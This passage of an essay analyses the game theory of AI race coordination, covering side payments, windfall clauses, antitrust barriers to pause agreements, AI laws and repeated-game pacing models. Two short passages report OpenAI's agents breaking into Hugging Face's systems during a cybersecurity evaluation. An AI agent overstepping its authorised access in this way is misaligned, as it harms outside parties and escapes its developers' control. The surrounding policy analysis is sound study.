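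In a simpler version for a prisoner's dilemma, each developer can offer to pay the other for playing Safe. Suppose both offer 2. If both play Safe, the payments cancel and each keeps its 6. A developer that switches to Fast earns 8 but owes its rival 2 and receives nothing, so it still ends up with 6.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked what happens if the players may make any binding offer, including offers that depend on what both do. They found that the outcome need not be efficient, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and courts enforce every promise for free. Each player uses its offers to change the game in its own favour, which may not be best for both.

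This can happen in the running example if the payoff from racing alone rises from 8 to 10. Row can offer Column slightly more than 3 to play Safe while Row races. Column accepts, because it would get only 3 by racing too. Row keeps almost 7, which is more than the 6 it would get if both played Safe.

Column can make the same offer in reverse. Each can also cancel the other's offers by promising to return any money it receives. Each developer can therefore secure almost 7, but together they can earn at most 12, so no set of offers keeps them at Safe/Safe. With the original payoff of 8 from racing alone, this strategy would earn a developer less than 5, so the mutual offers of 2 can hold. The threshold is a payoff of 9. Payments between developers, like fines, are least reliable when the prize is large.

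Jackson and Wilkie expect other institutions to develop where side payments fail, including limits on the contracts players may write, agents who hold deposits, and binding decisions by a third party. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, some efficient outcomes hold up better if the two players take turns offering side payments than if they make their offers simultaneously.

### Sharing the prize

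Unlike fines, damages and deposits, an agreement to share winnings doesn't require anyone to prove that a developer cut safety. Suppose Row and Column each promise the other half of whatever they earn. If only one plays Fast, they split its 8 and get 4 each. Each still gets 6 if both play Safe and 3 if both play Fast. This is the same table as with damages of 4, so Safe is strictly dominant. Any share above 37.5 percent would work. In practice, developers can share only money, but the payoffs also include prestige and danger.

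Under a *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies share the prize with the public by promising to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

Their version has two new quantities. The first is τ (tau), the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The second, here called *w*, measures how much a firm minds seeing the prize go to good causes. It runs from 0, if a donation is as good as keeping the money, to 1, if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause leaves firms competing as if their enmity were only

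*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*).

Firms take more care when they have less to gain from beating each other. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two firms know each other's capabilities, which lie between 0 and 2, and have an enmity of 0.5. The table uses their formulas and adds a *w* of 0.2. A firm that wins safely and keeps the whole prize gets a payoff of 1.

| Share of prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
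|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 |

The firms do best by pledging everything as long as *w* is below about 0.4, because they value the extra safety more than the money. With five firms, the limit rises to about 0.67, so they would sign even if they preferred a rival's victory to a donation. A more dangerous race is worth less to everyone in it, which makes the prize easier to give up. To prevent free-riding, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, as in an assurance contract.

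Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead, which looks too optimistic about the leader. In 56 percent of races in the two-firm example, the leader is far enough ahead to be fully safe without any clause. The pledge then costs the leader money without making it safer, so it would prefer to withdraw. The clause would then need outside enforcement against a company that is about to become very powerful.

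### When a safety standard lowers safety

A fine for playing Fast also needs a standard for what counts as Safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak standard can be worse than none. Its model has two companies in a supply chain. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model and gives it some level of safety, then a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product.

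A simple example shows how a standard can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5, so the product has a safety level of 1, and each earns 0.75.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.9. Safety falls from the 1 that the companies already reach to 0.9, because the generalist knows that the specialist must deliver 0.9 in any case. The generalist therefore adds nothing and earns 0.9, while the specialist has to do all the work and earns only 0.09.

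Setting standards for both companies can work much better. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 1 and the finished product must reach 2, each company adds 1 unit of safety and earns 1. Both earn more than they did without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. Without the standards, each company adds too little safety because it pays the full cost of its work but gets only half of the revenue. The two standards work like a binding agreement in a prisoner's dilemma.

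This example keeps the split of revenue fixed, but Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over it. They find that weak standards for specialists backfire in a wide range of settings if the generalist would otherwise have invested something in safety. Because the two companies are partners, the result doesn't apply directly to a race between rival developers. But the leading developers also sell their models to other companies, and a law that regulated only those customers could give a developer a reason to leave the safety work to them.

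### Messages, contracts and penalties among language models

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested these devices on language models. It contains 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, each structured as a simple game such as the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or chicken. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves and reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 percent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47 percent of the time on average, ranging from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

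The researchers then represented each device by adding a short paragraph to the prompt. The last column of the table shows the percentage-point change in how often the models' choices formed an equilibrium of the original game. Its figures come from the first version of the study, which had 2,009 scenarios.

| What the researchers told the model | Does this change its own payoffs? | Change in equilibrium play |
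|---|---|---|
| Message: the other side intends to cooperate | No | +3 |
| Contract: the other side has bound itself to cooperate | No | +4 |
| Payment: the other side will pay you to cooperate | Yes | −6 |
| Penalty: both sides have signed, and you will pay if you don't cooperate | Yes | −6 |
| Mediator: an independent expert recommends cooperating | No | −6 |

A large enough penalty makes cooperation an equilibrium, but the scores in the last column are still based on the payoffs from before the penalty, so a fall there isn't a sign of confusion.

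In that first version, all five devices made the best joint outcome more common, by 13 points (contracts) to 18 points (the mediator). A bare message therefore did about as well as a penalty, contrary to what cheap-talk theory predicts for a prisoner's dilemma. In the current version, the gains range from 3 points for contracts to 31 for the mediator, from a baseline of 62 percent. Messages and contracts made outcomes worse in the game of chicken.

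The newer results for contracts fit the theory better. The contract in these prompts binds only the rival, so a player in a prisoner's dilemma still has no reason to cooperate. In chicken, a player whose rival has committed to swerve does best by driving straight.

The mediator's success is harder to explain this way, since a recommendation doesn't change anyone's payoffs. The models may simply have followed advice in their instructions. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a summary of the first version by members of the team, describes the added paragraphs as prompt engineering. The models' choices also depended heavily on the story. When Cobben and colleagues removed it and showed only the payoffs, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from about 50 percent to about 3 percent.

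In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs. They told each model to maximize its own points in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma. In the contract version, the models proposed payments to each other and voted on the proposals. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 in the unmodified games, 0.59 when they played repeatedly, 0.70 with a mediator that could act for them and 0.80 with contracts.

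The models didn't share the gains from contracts equally. The non-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection is still an equilibrium under all of these devices, because the models can reject a contract or ignore a mediator.

Neither experiment can show how large a penalty must be to deter a company. The prompts in *GT-HARMBENCH* threaten "substantial" penalties without giving a figure, so the results can't be used to find thresholds like the 2 and 3 in the running example. A model also loses nothing when it "pays" a fine, whereas a company would weigh the fine and its chance of getting caught against the prize. The experiments are better evidence of the advice a company might get if it asked a language model whether to keep an agreement.

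## Who can enforce an agreement between rival developers

A penalty changes a developer's choice only if somebody can impose it. In the running example, the expected penalty for playing Fast has to exceed 3 to make Safe strictly dominant. The developers could ask a court to enforce a contract between them, or a government could set the penalty by law.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) arranges such devices in a series of steps. A company can first publish who inside it has the power to stop a project, which it can do without anyone else's agreement. A contract can then give that power to an outsider, and a law can make the arrangement last.

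### What a court needs

Suppose Row and Column sign a contract to play Safe, and Row believes that Column has cheated. A court must first be able to tell what Column promised. A ban on training runs above a stated amount of computing power before a stated date is definite enough. A promise to take "adequate time" over safety, the phrase in Amodei's first essay, probably isn't. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that is close to building AGI is similarly vague. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries less that OpenAI will move the goalposts than that "no goalposts exist".

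Row then has to prove the breach, and most of the evidence is inside Column's data centres. A lawsuit would let Row demand Column's records, but only if Row already has some evidence of cheating.

The remedy is a bigger problem, because American courts will enforce a sum the parties fixed in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss. They refuse to enforce a larger sum, which they call a penalty. In the running example, Row loses 6 when Column cheats. If a court won't award more than that, expected damages exceed 3 only when Row can prove more than half of all breaches. If Row can prove between a third and a half, the game is a stag hunt, and below a third both developers race.

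A bigger fine could in theory make up for weak detection, but the rule against penalties prevents this. The same rule limits large deposits, since a court may not let Row keep more than it lost. In practice, a court might count only 4 of the 6 as provable lost profit, which would tighten the limit further and require Row to prove more than three breaches in four. Harm to the public doesn't count, because the public isn't a party to the contract.

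Row could instead ask a court to order Column to stop its training run. Judges can refuse such orders, and often do if money would compensate the victim or if they would have to supervise the work closely. Row has a good argument that money can't make up for a lost race or a catastrophe, and courts are more willing to forbid an activity than to compel one. But Row would need the order before the run ended, so Column's lawyers could defeat the request by delaying the ruling until then.

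Even if a contract is perfectly enforceable, the parties can agree to end it. Suppose the payoff from racing alone rises from 8 to 14. The developers now earn a total of 14 if only Column races, compared with 12 if both are careful. Column can pay Row 7 to release it from the contract, leaving each with 7 instead of 6. No penalty, however large, can prevent this, because Row has agreed to waive it. Other people also bear the danger from racing, but they have no say in the release.

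One solution is to give an outsider the right to enforce the promise. OpenAI has had a binding agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, since he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A rival can't buy OpenAI out of the agreement, but the agreement doesn't bind any other developer.

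### Why the agreement may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. A coordinated pause might fall into this category because it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, as Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

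American courts won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law. Column could therefore break its promise and argue in court that the promise was illegal.

The legal risk depends on how the developers set up the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described four versions of a scheme in which a dangerous test result at one developer leads the others to pause too. The table shows Felstead's assessment of the legal risk alongside each version's effect on the payoffs.

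| Version | Antitrust risk | Effect on the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, since nobody has agreed to anything | Small, unless the public punishes a developer that carries on |
| The developers sign a contract with each other | High | Damages, if a court will enforce the contract |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | Lower, but still real | Similar, with an auditor to detect breaches |
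| A law requires the pause | None for obeying it | Depends on the legal penalty |

Felstead points out that commitment, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective but would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. The White House Accord avoids much of this risk because it doesn't limit speed.

Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and *treble damages* (three times the plaintiff's loss).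 In the running example, if each developer expected to lose more than 3 in such lawsuits, both would be better off racing than keeping the agreement.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, six days after the chief executives endorsed a slower pace. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and they cite his remark that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

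An obvious defence is that the statements were cheap talk and bound nobody. The plaintiffs may find stronger evidence in private contacts between the companies. Days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Shared standards and limits on pace

Antitrust law is more lenient toward developers that work together on safety without agreeing to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's public models in 2025. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and limit damages to the actual loss. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

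The line between setting a standard and agreeing to delay isn't always clear. Developers who adopt a standard requiring three months of testing before any release have also agreed to a delay. A standard for how to test, with no rule about when to release, is legally safer, but Gan's model suggests that it would do less to slow the race because it leaves the reward for finishing first unchanged.

Developers can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an opinion on a planned collaboration, but the answer often takes months, according to the legal website Just Security. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into whether to replace them. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a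 waiver suggests.

### Proposed exemptions

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill by U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training or release of AI, if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the restriction.

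The companies wouldn't need the department's approval. But if someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their conduct had another purpose. That could be hard for companies that also profit from weaker competition. The attorney general could seek an injunction against a pause likely to increase the overall risk, for example by helping a more dangerous developer. The notice would stay secret, so the public might never learn what the companies had agreed to.

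A similar House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would also require notice to the FTC. It covers exchanges of information and assistance to coordinate a delay but, unlike the Senate bill, doesn't expressly mention agreements. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The consumers who sued in September said in their complaint that Congress hadn't enacted one.

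Google endorsed the Schiff–Banks bill in a statement released by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). It praised the provisions on sharing threat intelligence and developing standards but didn't mention agreements to slow down.

An exemption would make an agreement legal without making it enforceable. The developers could sign the conditional agreement from the signing game, but a court would still refuse to enforce a penalty clause, and the developers could release each other. An exemption is therefore most useful in a stag hunt, where developers mainly need to talk and reassure each other.

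Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One would rather have the government regulate AI directly, arguing that the major developers have shown they won't control the risks themselves.

### Would coordination protect the leading companies?

AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his reasoning that regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the existing ones cooperate. *How to Govern the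 Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

This suspicion is reasonable because, as one of the Chamber's experts points out, industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. A Fortune (2026) columnist, replying to David Sacks's objection to making AI models wait for approval, notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict rules. The example shows that safety rules can coexist with competition, but not that competitors should write them. The comparison is also limited because opening a restaurant takes far less money than becoming an AI developer.

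Whether a rule favours large companies depends on its design. Expensive audits and licences favour them if everyone has to pay. A speed limit that applies only to the most capable models favours smaller companies, because they can catch up while the leaders are slowed. Felstead suggests tying any exemption for output limits to specific dangers, with a time limit and outside review. Those conditions would make it harder for the leaders to use a pause to protect their position, but a regulator would still have to detect attempts to do so.

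### Laws that bind everyone at once

Unlike a contract, a law can bind developers that refuse to sign, it can set a fine higher than the victim's loss, and developers can't release each other from it. Developers also aren't conspiring when they obey it. These differences help explain why a developer might ask to be bound by law. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

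According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, California's SB 53 was the first US law to regulate the developers of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The table compares the rules for the largest developers.

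| Law | Does it punish breaking a published safety plan? | Does it require a level of safety? | Does it limit speed? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Not directly | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the act sets no numerical limit | No | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

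SB 53 makes a published plan more than cheap talk, because a developer can now be fined for breaking it. But the developer writes the plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would have let Anthropic drop its promise to pause in this way. The risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less.

The bill New York's legislature originally passed barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines.

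The American fines are tiny compared with what a developer could gain by cutting safety. If doing so raised OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.4 trillion by a tenth of a percent, the gain would be $1.4 billion. California would have to prove 1,400 violations, each carrying the maximum fine of $1 million, to offset that.

European fines are more serious. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the same gain if the chance of proving a breach exceeded 93 percent. If cutting safety raised the developer's value by 1 percent, even the maximum fine would be far too small to outweigh the gain. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which may worry a developer more than the fine.

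Laws that don't mention AI can add to the expected penalty. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month.

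If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their agents. But the suit punishes harm only after it happens, and it doesn't make racing illegal. Amodei wants new rules in addition to existing liability, and argues that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company that fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives.

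### Bills in Congress

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. The AI publication Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
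- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In Gan's main example, the whole race lasts 18 months.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a more drastic bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes another bipartisan bill, which would use licensed auditors to look for safety incidents and set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. That fine has the same weakness as California's.

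The power to block a model could matter much more than a fine, because it doesn't depend on what a developer can pay. It also keeps a careful developer from losing the market to a careless rival. Suppose a blocked developer gets 0, a developer whose rival is blocked gets 6 if it was careful and 8 if it wasn't, and the other payoffs stay the same. If the regulator never blocks a careful developer and has at least a 48 percent chance of blocking each careless one, Safe is strictly dominant. If that chance is between 25 and 47 percent, the game is a stag hunt.

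However, a rule about releases doesn't stop a developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one. Several proposals therefore limit what happens inside the company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the US government:

1. **A temporary pause.** Developers stop improving their most capable models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
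2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** Developers use perhaps 70 percent to serve customers and 25 percent for safety work. They publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work, so auditors don't have to judge what counts as safety.
3. **A delay on using new models for research.** Developers automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days.
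4. **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors estimate the danger, and each company has to stay below a maximum, such as a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month.

The minimum shares would leave at most 5 percent of computing power for research on stronger models. In Gan's example, holding all three labs to that limit cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, even without more safety work.

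Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit would be the best system if regulators could run it well, but that it leaves the most room for incompetence and abuse. The level of the limit also matters, because a 1 percent monthly risk adds up to 11 percent over a year, and the total would be 30 percent if three companies each ran that risk independently.

### Where a national law stops

Suppose Row is in the United States and Column is in China. If an American law imposes an expected penalty above 3 for playing Fast, Row plays Safe whatever Column does. With the original payoffs, Column then plays Fast and gets 8, while Row gets 0. Sacks makes this argument when he writes that approval rules would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints".

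The payoff of 8 from racing alone may be too high, because Chinese developers partly depend on American ones. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable models to copy and less advanced research to steal. Amodei says the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills that would help restrain China. If such measures brought China's payoff from racing alone below 6, China would have a reason to match American caution.

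The EU's law reaches further than most, since it applies to foreign companies that sell their models in Europe. But a company can avoid it by not selling there, and a government that wants a powerful model for its own use doesn't need European customers. American and Chinese regulators can each fine the companies under their control, but neither country has to accept a fine from the other.

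## Agreements that enforce themselves through repeated play

An agreement between the United States and China would have to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each side keeps it because the other's later response would make a breach unprofitable. Rival companies are in much the same position if antitrust law prevents them from enforcing an agreement in court. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a slowdown if every competitor joined, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" of this kind.

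### The threat of racing forever

Suppose Row and Column play the original prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each sees what the other did after every round. Each plays Safe until either one plays Fast, then plays Fast forever. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*.

Whether the threat works depends on how much a developer cares about the next round. Let δ (delta) be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It combines impatience with the chance that the race continues. A developer that discounts the future by 5 percent a round, and sees a 10 percent chance that the race ends before the next one, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

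A developer that breaks the agreement gets 8 instead of 6 now, then 3 instead of 6 in every later round. All the later rounds together carry a weight of δ/(1 − δ), so the breach doesn't pay if

3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, δ ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4.

This condition is easy to meet. If δ is the chance that play continues after each round, as in the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), and a race that lasts 1.7 rounds on average meets the condition.

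But the calculation assumes that Column notices a breach after one round. If Row can play Fast for *m* rounds before Column responds, it collects 8 in each of them and 3 from then on. The condition becomes

δ^*m* ≥ 0.4.

A three-round lag raises the required δ from 0.4 to about 0.74, and a twelve-round lag raises it to 0.93. If a round is a month, no agreement with a twelve-round lag can hold between developers who see more than about a 7 percent chance each month that the race will end.

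Playing Fast in every round is still an equilibrium, as *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes, because nobody gains by being careful alone. Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, so whether the players trust each other matters again. Row does better with the grim trigger than with permanent racing only if it is at least 75 percent sure that Column will follow the trigger when δ is 0.5, or 11 percent sure when δ is 0.9.

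### When retaliation comes too late

Retaliation is useless once the race is over. Suppose each round of racing alone gives a developer a probability *w* of a permanent lead, after which it gets 8 in every round whatever its rival does. If the rival notices after one round, the agreement holds when

δ(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.4.

If *w* is above 0.6, the agreement fails however patient the players are. Smaller chances of a decisive win also weaken it, because they add up over the rounds in which a breach is hidden. With a δ of 0.9, the agreement can survive an eight-round detection lag if there is no chance of a decisive win, but only a four-round lag if the chance is 10 percent per round.

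Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a treaty that relies on devices built into AI chips to verify what the chips do. In their analysis, a defector restarts the race, and the treaty's stability depends on how much defecting raises the defector's chance of winning.

A known end date causes a different problem. In the last round nobody fears retaliation, so both developers play Fast. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they play Fast there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. AI developers don't know which round will be the last. But if they came to agree that the next big training run would decide the race, their cooperation could break down well before that run started. *Reputation and Repeated Games* doesn't treat an uncertain end date, or even endless play,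 as a satisfactory solution to this problem.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

After a breach, the grim trigger gives each developer 3 a round, when both could get 6 by cooperating again. Punishing Row therefore hurts Column too. If Row expects Column to resume cooperation for that reason, the threat of punishment does little to deter Row from cheating.

The agreement can still hold if the developers forgive cheating, provided they wait long enough. If they return to Safe after one round of mutual racing, δ has to be at least 0.67, and if they return after two rounds, it has to be at least 0.46. If they forgive immediately, a developer gains by cheating at any δ.

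A better punishment gives the injured side a reason to carry it out. For example, a developer that cheats might have to play Safe for one round while its rival plays Fast. The cheat gets 0 and the rival gets 8, so the rival would not want to waive the punishment. The cheat will accept it if refusing would only lead to the same demand in the next round and δ is at least 0.5. In an AI race, the cheat would have to stop advancing while the rival caught up or overtook it. It would be unlikely to agree if being overtaken might mean losing permanently, and the rival would still be cutting safety during the punishment.

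The threatened outcome also has to be bad for the other player. Under the rules of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, permanent racing hurts both players only if the maximum risk of losing everything is above about 13 percent. In the 10 percent group, a player who carried out a threat to race forever would have given the other player a small gain.

### A model of racing and pacing

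Fudenberg and Koh study a case in which the response is immediate and the danger is shared. Their model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the first section sketched, has four parts:

- Each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (paused) to 1 (flat out). Its capability is the total of its past speeds.
- A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
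- While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up.
- A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β.

Under the *racing* strategy, a firm always runs at full speed. Under *pacing*, a firm that is behind runs at full speed, while the leader stops at some point to wait for safety or its rival. Level firms run at full speed below the threshold, move at speed *g* on it, pause a little above it, and race if they are far above it.

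In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is a constant λ (lambda) anywhere above the threshold. Two comparisons then give the two cutoffs.

1. If both firms race instead of pacing, both speeds rise from *g* to 1, so each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If λ is below that figure, the extra growth is worth the danger, and firms won't stay at the threshold.
2. If the rival is going to race regardless, a leader that slows from 1 to *g* loses (1 − *g*)α of growth. If λ is above that figure, the leader would rather hold at the threshold for a while, even as its rival closes the gap. Permanent racing is then no longer an equilibrium.

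Between the two cutoffs, both strategies are equilibria. When the risk rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing as valuable as it is under the rising risk.

The table applies these formulas to invented numbers. A year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 80 percent and cuts its rival's by about a third (α = 0.6, β = 0.4). Safety advances at half the firms' full speed, and the firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. The cutoffs are then yearly risks of about 10 and 26 percent.

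| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Which strategies are equilibria? | Longest that level firms will pause for safety | Longest secrecy that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Racing | – | – |
| 11% | Both | 6 months | 7 months |
| 15% | Both | 18 months | 25 months |
| 30% | Pacing | 36 months | Any length |

The third column shows why it matters when the firms start. At a yearly risk of 15 percent, two evenly matched firms will pause if safety can catch up within 18 months. If safety needs longer, they keep racing, because waiting means giving up growth while the danger continues.

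In the middle region, a firm's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a leader that is on the threshold and slightly ahead. If the leader slows down and its rival paces after catching up, both stay safe for good. But if the leader expects its rival to keep racing, it races too, because slowing until the rival catches up would earn it about 1.5 percent less than racing from the start.

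Each firm's speed depends only on the firms' current positions, so pacing doesn't require them to punish past behaviour, although a grim trigger also works. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms that start level on the threshold can pace forever if and only if each prefers joint pacing to joint racing. Patience affects that preference, but there is no further condition like the 0.4 in the running example, because a rival that sees a breach responds before the cheat can gain from it. In the formula above, the lag *m* is therefore zero, which makes δ to the power of *m* equal to 1.

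Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advances at 80 percent of the firms' top speed instead of 50 percent, the cutoffs fall to yearly risks of about 4 and 11 percent, because firms give up less by keeping to the threshold. Safety research had the opposite effect in Gan's model, where labs can't respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too.

### Secret progress and distrust

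These results assume that each firm can see the other's capabilities. If a fixed delay separates developing a model from deploying it, a firm can race in secret during that time and build a lead that its rival can't take away.

At low risk, firms won't pace anyway, and at high risk they can keep pacing however long the delay is. At intermediate risk, they can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. The last column of the table gives the longest delay that works, which is shortest just above the lower cutoff, where pacing is barely better than racing. With any delay, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, although Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test here, which allows threats that a firm might not want to carry out.

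They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting them, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But this would help pacing only if the evaluators told rivals how capable the internal models are, and a company might admit evaluators to check safety but refuse to share that information.

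This part of the model also assumes that an internal AI system is harmless until the firm deploys it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so secret work can be dangerous even before deployment. A rival may also have less time to respond as a pause goes on, which a fixed delay can't capture.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, written two months earlier, studies firms that can't restart once they have stopped, and so can't retaliate. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, which is certain to happen eventually.

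They then let each firm suspect that the other is a type that never stops. In a case where rational firms would both like to stop at once, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other:

- With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

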